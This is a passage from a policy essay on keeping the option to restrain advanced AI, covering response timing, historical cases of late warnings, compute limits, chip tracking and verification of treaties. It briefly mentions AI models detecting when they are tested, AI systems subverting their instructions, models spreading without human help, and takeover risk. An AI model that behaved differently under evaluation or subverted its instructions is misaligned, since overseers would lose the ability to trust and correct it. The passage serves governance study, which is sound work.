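Officials who have contained a system still have to remove the threat before they restore normal services. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting the restrictions too early would recreate the conditions in which the incident began. Removing the threat might mean finding and disabling one faulty connection between systems after an accident, but it could take much longer after an adversarial incident, leaving people without services they need. Long interruptions to digital networks could break supply chains, and a loss of electricity could shut down life-support equipment.

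The Kill Switch Act deals with a small part of this. After an order, it would make a company tell customers how the order affected them and preserve the model's weights and records, which would help investigators. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring companies to be able to move essential work to a backup or an earlier version of the model.

Backups also matter before an emergency, because they affect whether anyone is willing to order a halt. Suppose, with invented figures, that a halt would cost $2 billion and prevent an incident costing $100 billion. The halt is worth ordering if the chance of the incident is above 2 per cent. If backups cut the cost of the halt to $500 million, the threshold falls to 0.5 per cent, so officials could act on much weaker evidence and would have less to fear from a false alarm.

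*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, makes a similar recommendation for a different reason. Jackson expects that damaging AI incidents may become a regular part of life, and argues that resilience should be central to national AI strategy. Gruetzemacher would prioritise food, medicines, spare power capacity, and hardware that lets people physically shut down energy systems. He thinks this would be politically easier than slowing AI development. A government can stockpile medicines and practise restarting the electricity grid before deciding how likely AI takeover is, and these preparations would also help in an ordinary blackout.

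## How a response can come too late though the threat was seen early

Emergency powers, backups and circuit-breakers protect people only if somebody puts them in place beforehand. Any response to a warning takes time to accept, time to negotiate and time to carry out, and it works only if

time to believe + time to agree + time to build < time until the response window closes.

The response window is the period in which a given response is still possible and would still work. It may close well before there is a disaster that everyone can see.

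Suppose, with invented figures, that experts warn of an AI takeover ten years before it becomes impossible to prevent. Leaders take four years to believe them, three to agree on a defence and five to build it. The defence is ready after twelve years, two years too late.

| Change to the example | Years needed | Years available | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 10 | 2 years late |
| Leaders believe the warning after one year | 9 | 10 | 1 year to spare |
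| Building starts while leaders are still negotiating | 9 | 10 | 1 year to spare |
| Leaders settle for a defence that takes two years to build | 9 | 10 | 1 year to spare |
| The warning comes three years earlier, but leaders take three years longer to believe it | 15 | 13 | 2 years late |

A defence that takes five years to build has to be under way by year five. At that point the leaders in the example have believed the warning for only a year and are still negotiating. With five years left, they may feel that they have time, but it is already too late to build the defence in time.

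An earlier warning does not help if people spend the extra years waiting. They have some reason to wait, because evidence about a distant danger is usually weak.

### Why the evidence arrives late

David Collingridge, a technology policy researcher at Aston University, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, society can change its course cheaply, but nobody can predict its effects well. By the time the effects are clear, people have built their work and investments around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. A city can easily ban a new kind of vehicle when a hundred people own one, but it doesn't yet know whether the vehicles are dangerous. It may find out only when half its residents drive one to work. The Collingridge dilemma, as this is now known, is one reason to worry that AI could pass a point of no return before people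 agree that it is dangerous.

Rising powers are also easiest to stop when their intentions are least certain. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives the example of Britain and Hitler. Shortly after Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, was prepared to believe that this was a first step towards expansion in the east, but he warned against rushing to that conclusion. A few days before war began in 1939, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the east. By then Britain was much surer of Hitler's aims, but Germany had already absorbed Austria and broken up Czechoslovakia.

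Whether to wait for better evidence depends on how much harder the threat will be to stop later. Suppose, again with invented figures, that stopping a rising power would mean a loss of 5 today or 40 in ten years, when everyone will know whether it is hostile. Failing to stop a hostile power would mean a loss of 100. Acting today means a loss of 5 whether or not the power is hostile. Waiting means a loss of 40 if it is hostile and nothing if it isn't, so acting today is better if the chance of hostility is above 12.5 per cent. If the power will be unstoppable in ten years, waiting risks a loss of 100, and the threshold falls to 5 per cent.

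### Why a promise of restraint may not help

The threatened state might hope to avoid this choice by making a deal while it is still strong. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explains why such a deal can fail even when both sides want it. In what he calls a commitment problem, both sides would prefer some agreement to war, but at least one will have a reason to break it later.

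Suppose two states dispute land worth 100, and a war would cost each of them 10. The declining state has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war today, but only a 30 per cent chance once the rising state has grown. War today is therefore worth 60 to the declining state and 20 to the rising one. Both would do better by permanently dividing the land 70 to 30. But once the rising state is stronger, it can secure 80, because the declining state can then expect only 20 from a war. The declining state can foresee this, so it attacks now, because war today is worth 60 to it and the later peace only 20.

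In Fearon's full model the states divide the prize again in every period, and the rising state can give up all of it in the first. Let *p*₁ be the rising state's chance of winning a war now and *p*₂ its chance from the next period onward. Let *c* be the declining state's cost of war, measured against one period's value of the prize, and *δ* the weight, between 0 and 1, that a state gives to the next period compared with this one. The declining state attacks if

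*δp*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − *δ*)².

If *p*₁ is 0.3, *p*₂ is 0.7, *δ* is 0.9 and *c* is 1, the left side is 0.33 and the right side is 0.01, so war follows.

The declining state in this model fears a peace on worse terms, though it need not expect an attack. Neither state misjudges the other or is especially greedy. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise not to push Austria too hard in the Balkans, but once Russia was stronger, Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive policy. Fearon thinks the promise would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing.

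Powell finds that large, rapid shifts in power lead to several kinds of war, including wars over territory that would make its new owner stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands near Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use any advantage to press for more. A rising state can sometimes avoid war by giving up part of its new strength. In earlier centuries, European powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains.

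A sincere promise therefore preserves the threatened side's chance to respond only if something will still hold the other side to it once that side is stronger. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an online essay, applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence and concludes there is a significant risk that one will attack before another succeeds.

### Demosthenes' warnings to Athens

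Philip II became king of Macedon, north of the main Greek cities, in about 359 BC. The Macedonian monarchy had long been weak, so the Athenians had little reason to fear him. As Clarke (2021) recounts in *Was war inevitable between Philip and Athens?*, Philip promised to capture Amphipolis for them in exchange for Pydna, which they controlled, but then took both cities for himself.

In his speech *Philippic 1* (351 BC, translated in 1912), the politician Demosthenes told the Athenian assembly that Philip of Macedon would not be content with what he had. He complained above all about how slowly Athens responded. Its festivals took place on time because the law settled long beforehand who would pay for each chorus. But the Athenians appointed the men responsible for their warships only after hearing of an attack, and then argued about money and who should go on board. Their expeditions to Methone,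 Pagasae and Potidaea had all been late. Philip made the delays worse by attacking in winter or during the strong summer winds, when Athenian ships could not reach him.

Demosthenes wanted Athens to prepare before it knew where Philip would strike. He asked for fifty warships ready to sail, and for a permanent force of 2,000 infantry, 200 cavalry and ten fast warships that could winter on the northern islands and raid the Macedonian coast. Rations would cost about 92 talents a year. He conceded that Athens could not yet face Philip in open battle. He told the Athenians to raise a small army and add to it, rather than vote again for a huge one that would exist only on paper. In terms of the timing condition, he was trying to get most of the building done before the Athenians agreed on any particular campaign.

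Two years later Philip attacked Olynthus, a powerful city near Macedon. Athens had already committed troops to an expedition on the island of Euboea, which Demosthenes had opposed. According to an introduction to *Olynthiac I*, another of his speeches, the Athenians sent 17 ships, 2,000 infantry and 300 cavalry after a last appeal from Olynthus, but storms delayed them and they arrived too late. Philip destroyed the city in 348.

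Athens made peace with Philip in 346. By 341, in *On the Chersonese*, Demosthenes was repeating his old complaint that Philip always had an army ready and struck first, while the Athenians waited for news and then prepared in confusion. In *Philippic 3*, he compared Athens to a ship whose crew must act while it is still afloat, because "when the sea has overwhelmed it, zeal is useless". He proposed sending envoys to the other Greeks and even to the king of Persia. He thought even delay would be useful, because Athens was at war with one man rather than a well-organised state.

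The most important ally was Thebes, a strong city between Philip and Athens that had long been on bad terms with the Athenians. In 339 Philip seized Elatea, from which he could threaten both cities. Demosthenes describes what followed in *On the Crown*, a speech he gave nine years later. The news reached Athens in the evening, and by dawn the citizens had filled the assembly. The herald asked repeatedly who wished to speak, but nobody came forward. Demosthenes then proposed that the Athenians march out to encourage Philip's opponents in Thebes, and offer the Thebans help without asking for anything in return.

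Thebes joined Athens against Philip. Demosthenes says that his alliances brought in 15,000 infantry and 2,000 cavalry, not counting the allies' own citizen soldiers. He also says that the Athenians and Thebans fought well in two early engagements. But in 338 Philip defeated them at Chaeronea, and Athens lost its independence in foreign affairs. The alliance that Demosthenes thought essential came together quickly once the danger was obvious, but that was twelve years after his first warning.

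Demosthenes' account is self-serving. He was answering his rival Aeschines, who blamed him for the disaster, and he accused Aeschines of taking Philip's money. Romm notes in *The First Career Politician* that Athenian politics rewarded slander and that historians remain sharply divided over Demosthenes. Much of what we know about the warning comes from Demosthenes himself because, as Cawkwell points out in *The Crowning of Demosthenes*, the great histories of the period survive only in fragments.

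### Would earlier action have stopped Philip?

Cawkwell's earlier article *The Defence of Olynthus* (1962) questions whether Demosthenes' plan made military sense. Athens had found it hard to secure the Macedonian coast even in the previous century, when it was strong and Macedon was weak. Cawkwell thinks that by Demosthenes' time, fighting Philip so far from home and close to his base was probably too much for Athens. A larger force than Demosthenes proposed might have cost four times as much, and Philip would have gained from the expense alone, because Athens could not have kept it up.

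Cawkwell is more impressed by what Athens did in 352, when Philip marched towards Thermopylae, the pass into central Greece. The Athenians sent 5,400 men, who apparently got there before any other ally and stopped him. This suggests that Athens could respond quickly and successfully at a strong position nearer home, but lacked the means to win a long war in the north. If so, Olynthus fell mostly because Athens lacked capacity, and sending a fleet sooner would only have delayed its fall.

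Brunt (1969), in *Euboea in the Time of Philip II*, agrees that Athens could not afford a long northern war but thinks it should still have done all it could. Better help could have kept Olynthus fighting for longer, and in that time Philip might have been killed or had to turn back to defend Macedon. An assassin did kill Philip in 336, but by then his son Alexander was twenty and able to hold the kingdom together. In 348 Alexander had been about eight. A delay can therefore be worth the effort even if it doesn't bring victory closer, as long as something else might change in the meantime.

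The defeat at Chaeronea is harder to classify. An alliance with Thebes some years earlier would have given Athens more time to prepare, and might have kept Philip out of central Greece. But Thebes had sided with Philip in an earlier war, so Athens could not have secured that alliance just by asking sooner. The two cities' quarrel was a coordination failure that used up time they needed.

### Poland–Lithuania's reform of 1791

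Poland–Lithuania, a large joint state in eastern Europe, had an unmistakable warning in 1772, when Russia, Prussia and Austria took almost a third of its territory. It was poorly placed to respond because any single member of its parliament, the Sejm, could veto legislation. Russia preferred a weak neighbour, so it had made itself the guarantor of the constitution that allowed this veto.

The reformers got their opportunity when Russia went to war with the Ottoman Empire in 1787. A new Sejm met in October 1788, under a procedure that suspended the veto, and voted to expand the army from about 20,000 men to 100,000. It could not raise the money and later settled for 65,000. In 1790 it made a defensive alliance with Prussia. On 3 May 1791 it adopted a constitution that abolished the veto, made the throne hereditary instead of elective, and strengthened the government.

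Russia made peace with the Ottomans in January 1792, which freed its army. A group of Polish nobles who opposed Poland's new constitution asked Catherine the Great to intervene, and in May she sent in nearly 100,000 troops. Prussia refused to help Poland, saying it had never agreed to defend the constitution. The smaller, inexperienced Polish army won some engagements, but the king gave up after about two months. Russia and Prussia took more land in 1793. After an uprising failed, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what was left in 1795, and the Polish state disappeared.

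The reformers believed the warning and eventually agreed on a sensible response. But they took two and a half years to pass the constitution, and Russia's army was free eight months later. They could hardly have started much sooner, because before 1787 Russia would probably have stopped them.

Their response also gave Russia a reason to act. This was Fearon's commitment problem with the weaker country rising, because a reformed Poland could not credibly promise to keep deferring to Russia once it had a proper army. Catherine may well have intended to restore her influence anyway, since the Sejm had been defying her since 1788. But the constitution made waiting worse for her, because Poland would have become harder to control each year.

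A response that provokes the adversary brings the deadline closer. In the ten-year example, work on the defence begins in year seven and takes five years. If the adversary notices at once and can attack within two years, the deadline becomes year nine instead of year ten, and the defence is three years late. Starting sooner would not help, because the adversary could still attack three years before the defence was ready. The defenders would have to build faster than the adversary could react, hide the work, or start while the adversary was busy, as the Poles did.

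*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at a Glance, summarises work by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro. They argue that if everyone could see a military programme before it produced results, the threat of attack would deter the state from starting it. States therefore have reason to keep such programmes secret or ambiguous, so their rivals have to guess what they are doing and may go to war on that basis.

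### Acting against a threat that would not have come

Clarke thinks Demosthenes made the opposite mistake from the one he saw in the Athenians. In Clarke's view, Philip mainly wanted to secure his borders and would have left Athens alone as a minor power if it had not interfered with him. When an Athenian general, Diopeithes, raided Philip's territory and allies in the late 340s, Philip asked for arbitration instead of marching against him. Philip passed up several chances to invade Attica, the region around Athens. Clarke concludes that the battle of Chaeronea would not have happened without Demosthenes and his coalition.

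Clarke accepts that Athens may have been right to be afraid, because Philip seized its grain ships in 340 and could have starved it. Philip's patience is also consistent with a plan to deal with Athens last. But the episode with Diopeithes counts against the way Athens prepared, because the city provoked Philip without paying for a force that could stop him. By Demosthenes' own account, Athens sent Diopeithes, its general, no money, so he lived on what he could collect from others.

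Fear that it will soon be too late to act can lead to disastrous wars. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon thinks Germany's fear of Russia made German leaders much more willing to risk war, though he does not think it caused the First World War by itself. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq partly to stop weapons programmes that turned out not to exist. Such mistakes are often harder to recognise than a late response, because a government that has destroyed a supposed threat can always say that the threat would have grown.

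Some of these mistakes are unavoidable, because a precaution that does little harm can be worth taking even when the threat is probably not real. A war is much harder to justify. If the only way to stop the threat in the earlier example is a war that does 60 units of harm, the war is justified only if the threat is more than 60 per cent likely to be real, even though waiting would be fatal if the threat is real.

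Precautions that might provoke an attack fall in between. Suppose the precaution that costs 5 has a one in ten chance of provoking an otherwise peaceful power to attack, causing a loss of 100. The precaution is then worth taking only if the probability of danger is above about 14 per cent, rather than 5. A government that believes the danger is around 10 per cent should look for a precaution that alarms the other side less, even if it costs somewhat more.

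## How the ability to restrain AI could be lost before agreement

A government that isn't convinced AI is dangerous may still want to be able to restrain it later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how governments could lose that ability before they agree to use it. Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which favours halting the development of superintelligence, so he has a reason to stress how little time is left. But most of his argument concerns chips, software and inspections, so people who disagree with him about the danger can still assess it.

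### The rules governments would have to enforce

Barnett assumes rules based on a treaty he helped draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The main rule limits training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The draft would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission, and people could keep using existing models. The upper limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many operations.

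To enforce the limit, governments would gather AI chips into monitored data centres. Nobody else could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴ operations, so a small hidden cluster would be a poor way to break it, but they would reach 10²² operations in about 18 days.

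The draft would also restrict research that makes AI more capable in general or helps people train models across many small clusters. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and each country would let others check that it was complying.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would forgo useful AI, give up America's lead, hurt industry, and carry some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also accept that the political will for it does not exist.

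### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett lists 15 developments that could make such rules costly or impossible to enforce. He rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | – | Nobody can track existing chips; nobody can track new production | People defeat the monitoring of chips |
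| Limits on training | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, or gains from running models for longer | Training across many small clusters; research limits fail | – |
| Dangerous models | Somebody builds one; somebody releases one; one spreads without human help | – | – |
| Politics | – | Society depends on AI or the public supports it; the balance of power changes | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; states will not enforce the rules |

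These ratings are Barnett's judgements, but they follow a plausible pattern. Everything in the first column involves knowledge or software, which people can copy at almost no cost and cannot reliably destroy. Leaders could fix most of the problems in the last column by changing their minds.

Governments can lose track of chips through ordinary trade as well as smuggling. Suppose a dealer buys several hundred chips, resells them in small lots and keeps no records. Years later, governments agree on a limit and ask owners to register their chips. Some owners don't, and inspectors have no invoices to help them trace the chips. A rival government can't tell whether the missing chips are lost or hidden. If there are enough of them for a large training run, no government can be confident that its rivals are respecting the limit.

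For now, inspectors could find most AI chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. But Stewart (2026), in the newsletter's October issue, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At the H100 price above, $3 billion would buy about 96,000 chips. Barnett says that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips.

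The number of missing chips matters more than their share of the total. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. At that rate, if 1 per cent of capacity stayed untracked, the untracked amount would grow almost sevenfold in two years.

Dangerous models raise a different problem because they are much easier to run than to train. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train may run on only a few. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, greatly help build a model that could, or do either after someone modified it.

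Suppose an American company trains such a model, and the US government orders it to delete every copy. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and the company will have saved many versions on different machines during training. Even if the company obeys, China has no way to confirm that no copy survives. Both governments would then have to monitor every computer that could run the model, including small clusters that the original rules did not cover. If the company had published the weights, thousands of people might already have copies, and the extreme countermeasures that RAND examined would not reliably stop every copy.

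Political support for restraint can disappear more gradually. A hospital might start using AI to schedule operations, find that it works well, and stop training people to do the job. If other organisations do the same, and investors fund data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, restraint would disrupt services and reduce the value of those investments. Patients, managers and shareholders would then all have reason to oppose it. Hawaii's planters came to depend on the American sugar trade in much the same way. Barnett suggests letting people keep using existing models, which would make restraint much less disruptive. He also notes that lost jobs or serious misuse could turn the public against AI.

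These developments can reinforce one another. If dangerous models need fewer chips, inspectors have to visit smaller sites. Governments that would have accepted inspections at a few large data centres may refuse them at these smaller sites, especially if some are military.

### How better algorithms erode a limit

Better algorithms can undermine a limit on compute even if governments find every chip. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Barnett cites estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

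If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, it takes log *F* / log *r* years to fall by a factor of *F*. A thousandfold fall takes about 3 / 0.477 = 6.3 years if *r* is 3, and about 3 / 1.778 = 1.7 years if *r* is 60.

Suppose training an AI to have a dangerous ability takes 10²⁵ operations today, ten times the proposed upper limit. Sixteen H100 chips would need about 50 years for that training. If the number of operations needed fell a thousandfold, to 10²², the same chips could finish in 18 days without anyone's permission.

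In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) found slower progress in small experiments. They combined training recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times more efficient. If those gains multiply, training became about 44 times more efficient in six years, or 1.9 times per year.

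| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for a tenfold fall | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times (from Patel and Han's results) | 3.6 years | 10.9 years |
| 2.8 times (Ho and colleagues) | 2.2 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 times (Barnett's lowest estimate) | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 60 times (Barnett's highest estimate) | 7 months | 1.7 years |

Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations, and some improvements may help only at larger scales, so their results don't rule out the faster estimates. The results do suggest a gap in the proposed rules. If most of the progress comes from data, governments would have to restrict work on better data as well as research on algorithms to stop it.

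Governments could respond to algorithmic progress by lowering the limits on compute, but each reduction would require them to inspect more computers. Barnett thinks enforcement would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. The limits would therefore give governments more time, and how much depends heavily on whether they can also slow research.

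### How fast AI is moving

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well 13 of its models, after pretraining, predicted unseen text from its own code. The measure was log-perplexity, which falls as predictions improve. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

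Some of that acceleration may be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, the anonymous commentator gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then benefited from two years of accumulated research at once. If so, progress should slow once OpenAI has caught up. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

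Other evidence of acceleration does not depend on OpenAI's figures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of it in three of four capability measures, before most of this year's new models came out. The acceleration came from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

AI is also doing more of the research that produces better AI. Anthropic estimates that AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August (cited in Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). Anthropic used its own models to make this estimate, so it may be too high, but even a much smaller increase would be large for five months.

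Whether this leads to runaway progress depends partly on whether the automated workforce grows fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Researchers describe this balance with a number, *r* (unrelated to the *r* above). After full automation, progress would speed up if *r* is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They acknowledge that the data are limited and that chip shortages, a lack of useful data or long training runs could prevent this.

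*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who know more about the latest systems but also have more incentive to believe in them.

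Chip supply is growing quickly but more steadily. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock of AI computing power has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022.

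Models that anyone can download are close behind the leading ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that the gap was about three months in early December. Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM 5.3, a downloadable model, wrote working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. If a company in one country builds a dangerous model, governments may therefore have only months before someone elsewhere publishes a similar one.

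### How long laws and treaties take

| Agreement or law | Start | Took effect | Time taken | Fall in compute needed over that time, at 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Test-ban talks opened in October 1958 | October 1963 | 5 years | About 230-fold |
| START I treaty on nuclear weapons | Talks opened in June 1982 | December 1994 | 12.4 years | More than 800,000-fold |
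| EU powers over general-purpose AI | Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 | August 2026 | 5.3 years | About 330-fold |

The START figure is not a forecast, because no trend in algorithms is certain to last 12 years. But a compute limit chosen at the start of any of these processes would have been badly out of date by the end. Europe had a related problem with its law, which had no special rules for general-purpose models when it was first proposed. Legislators added them during the negotiations.

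Grave threats can lead even rivals to cooperate deeply and fairly quickly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence of this. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed the nuclear test ban less than ten months after the missile crisis. They did so partly by leaving out underground tests, which were harder than other tests to detect from a distance and for which they could not agree on inspections. A limit on AI training would be harder to check without inspections than the tests they banned, so it may be more like START, which allowed intrusive inspections but took nine years to negotiate.

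### Reasons to wait

Barnett admits that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance. Nobody knows how many missing chips would be too many, or can tell before a model is trained what it will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act early. A critic could reply that a deadline nobody can identify can justify acting at any time, and that fear of missing such a deadline has started wars.

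The reply is a stronger objection to drastic measures than to inexpensive ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20 per cent chance that governments will want to restrain AI within five years, and that tracking chips from now on would raise their chance of succeeding from 50 to 70 per cent. Tracking would then raise the overall chance of successful restraint by 4 percentage points, so it would be worth doing if it cost less than 4 per cent of the value of successful restraint. Governments could make that judgement without knowing when they will lose the ability to restrain AI. The same calculation would not justify an immediate halt, which would cost far more.

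Governments might also wait because verification may improve. Today inspectors might have to switch chips off to be sure nobody is misusing them, whereas better devices could let ordinary work continue. New chips could also soon outnumber old ones. If capacity keeps growing by a factor of 2.6 a year and every new chip reports its location from today, such chips will provide about 85 per cent of capacity in two years. If the requirement starts a year later, they will provide only about 62 per cent by the same date. Growth therefore raises the tracked share of capacity once a rule is in place, but until then it adds more untracked chips.

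Public concern may also grow faster than the options for restraining AI shrink. Within months of the Hugging Face break-in, the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown, which would have been hard to imagine a year earlier. A frightened public could overcome the influence of AI companies and persuade governments to accept inspections. But it could not make people forget a better algorithm or recover every copy of a published model. Public concern therefore helps most if it grows before the algorithm is known and the model is published.

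The best reason for caution about acting early is the harm it could do. A strict limit could delay medical discoveries, and officials might set it at the wrong level or keep it after the technology had changed. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except one it favoured. Inspectors could also steal trade secrets. Scher and colleagues would let the parties revise the limits, which would help keep them up to date but also give companies something to lobby for. These problems apply mostly to limits, rather than to preparations such as a register of large chip purchases. A register could be badly designed too, but that would do much less harm than wrongly stopping research.

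### Measures that keep the option open

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives preliminary ratings, as of July 2025, of how ready various measures are. "High" means no technological hurdle remains, "medium" means the measure needs significant work, and "low" means not even a working prototype exists.

| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
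| High | Tracking chip shipments through manufacturers; inspecting data centres; required reporting of capabilities; protected channels for whistleblowers |
| Medium | Moving chips into declared data centres; restricting chipmaking equipment; securing model weights; defining dangerous levels of capability |
| Low | Tracking a chip's location with built-in hardware; monitoring its use with built-in hardware |

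Chip tracking should probably come first. Governments could start with sales records, which need no new technology, and later require location hardware in new chips. Barnett would also have small customers rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. These customers would still have access to AI, and the chips would stay in places that are easy to inspect, but the customers would depend more on a few cloud companies.

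**A concentrated supply chain** makes new chips easier to track than old ones. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and they rely on a few suppliers for machines and memory. Barnett recommends export controls to stop chipmaking equipment from spreading, or at least to keep it in countries likely to accept inspections later. However, a country cut off from the equipment has more reason to build its own. Controls might therefore slow the spread for some years but leave a second supply chain whose owner has little reason to cooperate.

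Research on monitoring would give governments better ways to check compliance with an agreement. Baker and colleagues say inspectors have to confirm both that declared work is what its owner says it is and that nobody is doing undeclared work. For example, a data centre might declare work that should keep its chips busy 60 per cent of the time. If meters show electricity use consistent with 90 per cent, the owner would have to explain the difference. Inspectors could then rerun part of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and compare the results.

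Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify compliance: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three need no new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat. The first three could give stronger assurance, but unless much more research is done, it will probably be possible to evade them. Trials at willing companies could begin before any treaty, and failures found in a trial would do little damage.

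Governments would learn from reporting when they might need to act. Barnett wants companies to report dangerous capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests tracking how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their research spending between people and computing, and how often AI systems subvert their instructions. Such figures could show that AI was taking over research before this was obvious from its products.

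So far Washington has relied mostly on companies' goodwill. In late September six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The audits could still establish useful habits, but a company that was hiding something could stop cooperating.

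**Diplomacy** is slow, so it has to start early. Barnett suggests that the United States and China begin by telling each other where their large data centres are and what their models can do. Each could check some of the other's reports against satellite pictures and electricity records, and so learn whether they were honest before relying on them for anything more important. The two countries could start with their new dialogue, but political support for it is uncertain. Days after announcing it, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

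### Commitments triggered by test results

If–then commitments let people who disagree about the danger agree on limits. Someone who expects AI never to reach the threshold that triggers the limits should see almost no downside to the commitment, while someone who expects AI to reach it next year should value the commitment highly. OpenAI's proposed limits on perplexity are commitments of this kind.

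A trigger works only if it uses a good measure. Anthropic's Kaplan objects to perplexity partly because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and follow instructions. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same perplexity but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Companies also prepare text for their models in different ways, so Mowshowitz expects the same perplexity to mean different things at different companies.

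Testing abilities directly avoids this problem but creates others. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Models can detect when they are being tested, and a company may prefer not to look for a result that would stop its work. An agreement could use several measures, have outsiders run the tests, and treat a missing or unclear result as a reason to pause. The last rule would make a company bear the consequences of its own testing delays, but it would also cause some unnecessary pauses.

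Companies also need a reason to keep their promise to stop once the test gives the agreed result. The company that reaches the limit first will probably be the closest to an enormous prize, and so have the most to gain by breaking its promise. Rivals who expect this may not stop either. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, and signing an agreement does not solve it. A law with severe penalties might hold companies within one country to their promises. Countries would need to be able to detect each other's large training runs and respond before they finished, which requires chip tracking and monitoring.

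The trigger also has to leave enough time for the response. A company can stop a training run within days, so it can wait for a test result before deciding. Chip tracking, monitoring equipment and trained inspectors take years to put in place, so governments would have to start on them before anyone knows whether the trigger will ever be met.

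## When warnings worked, and how far history applies to AI

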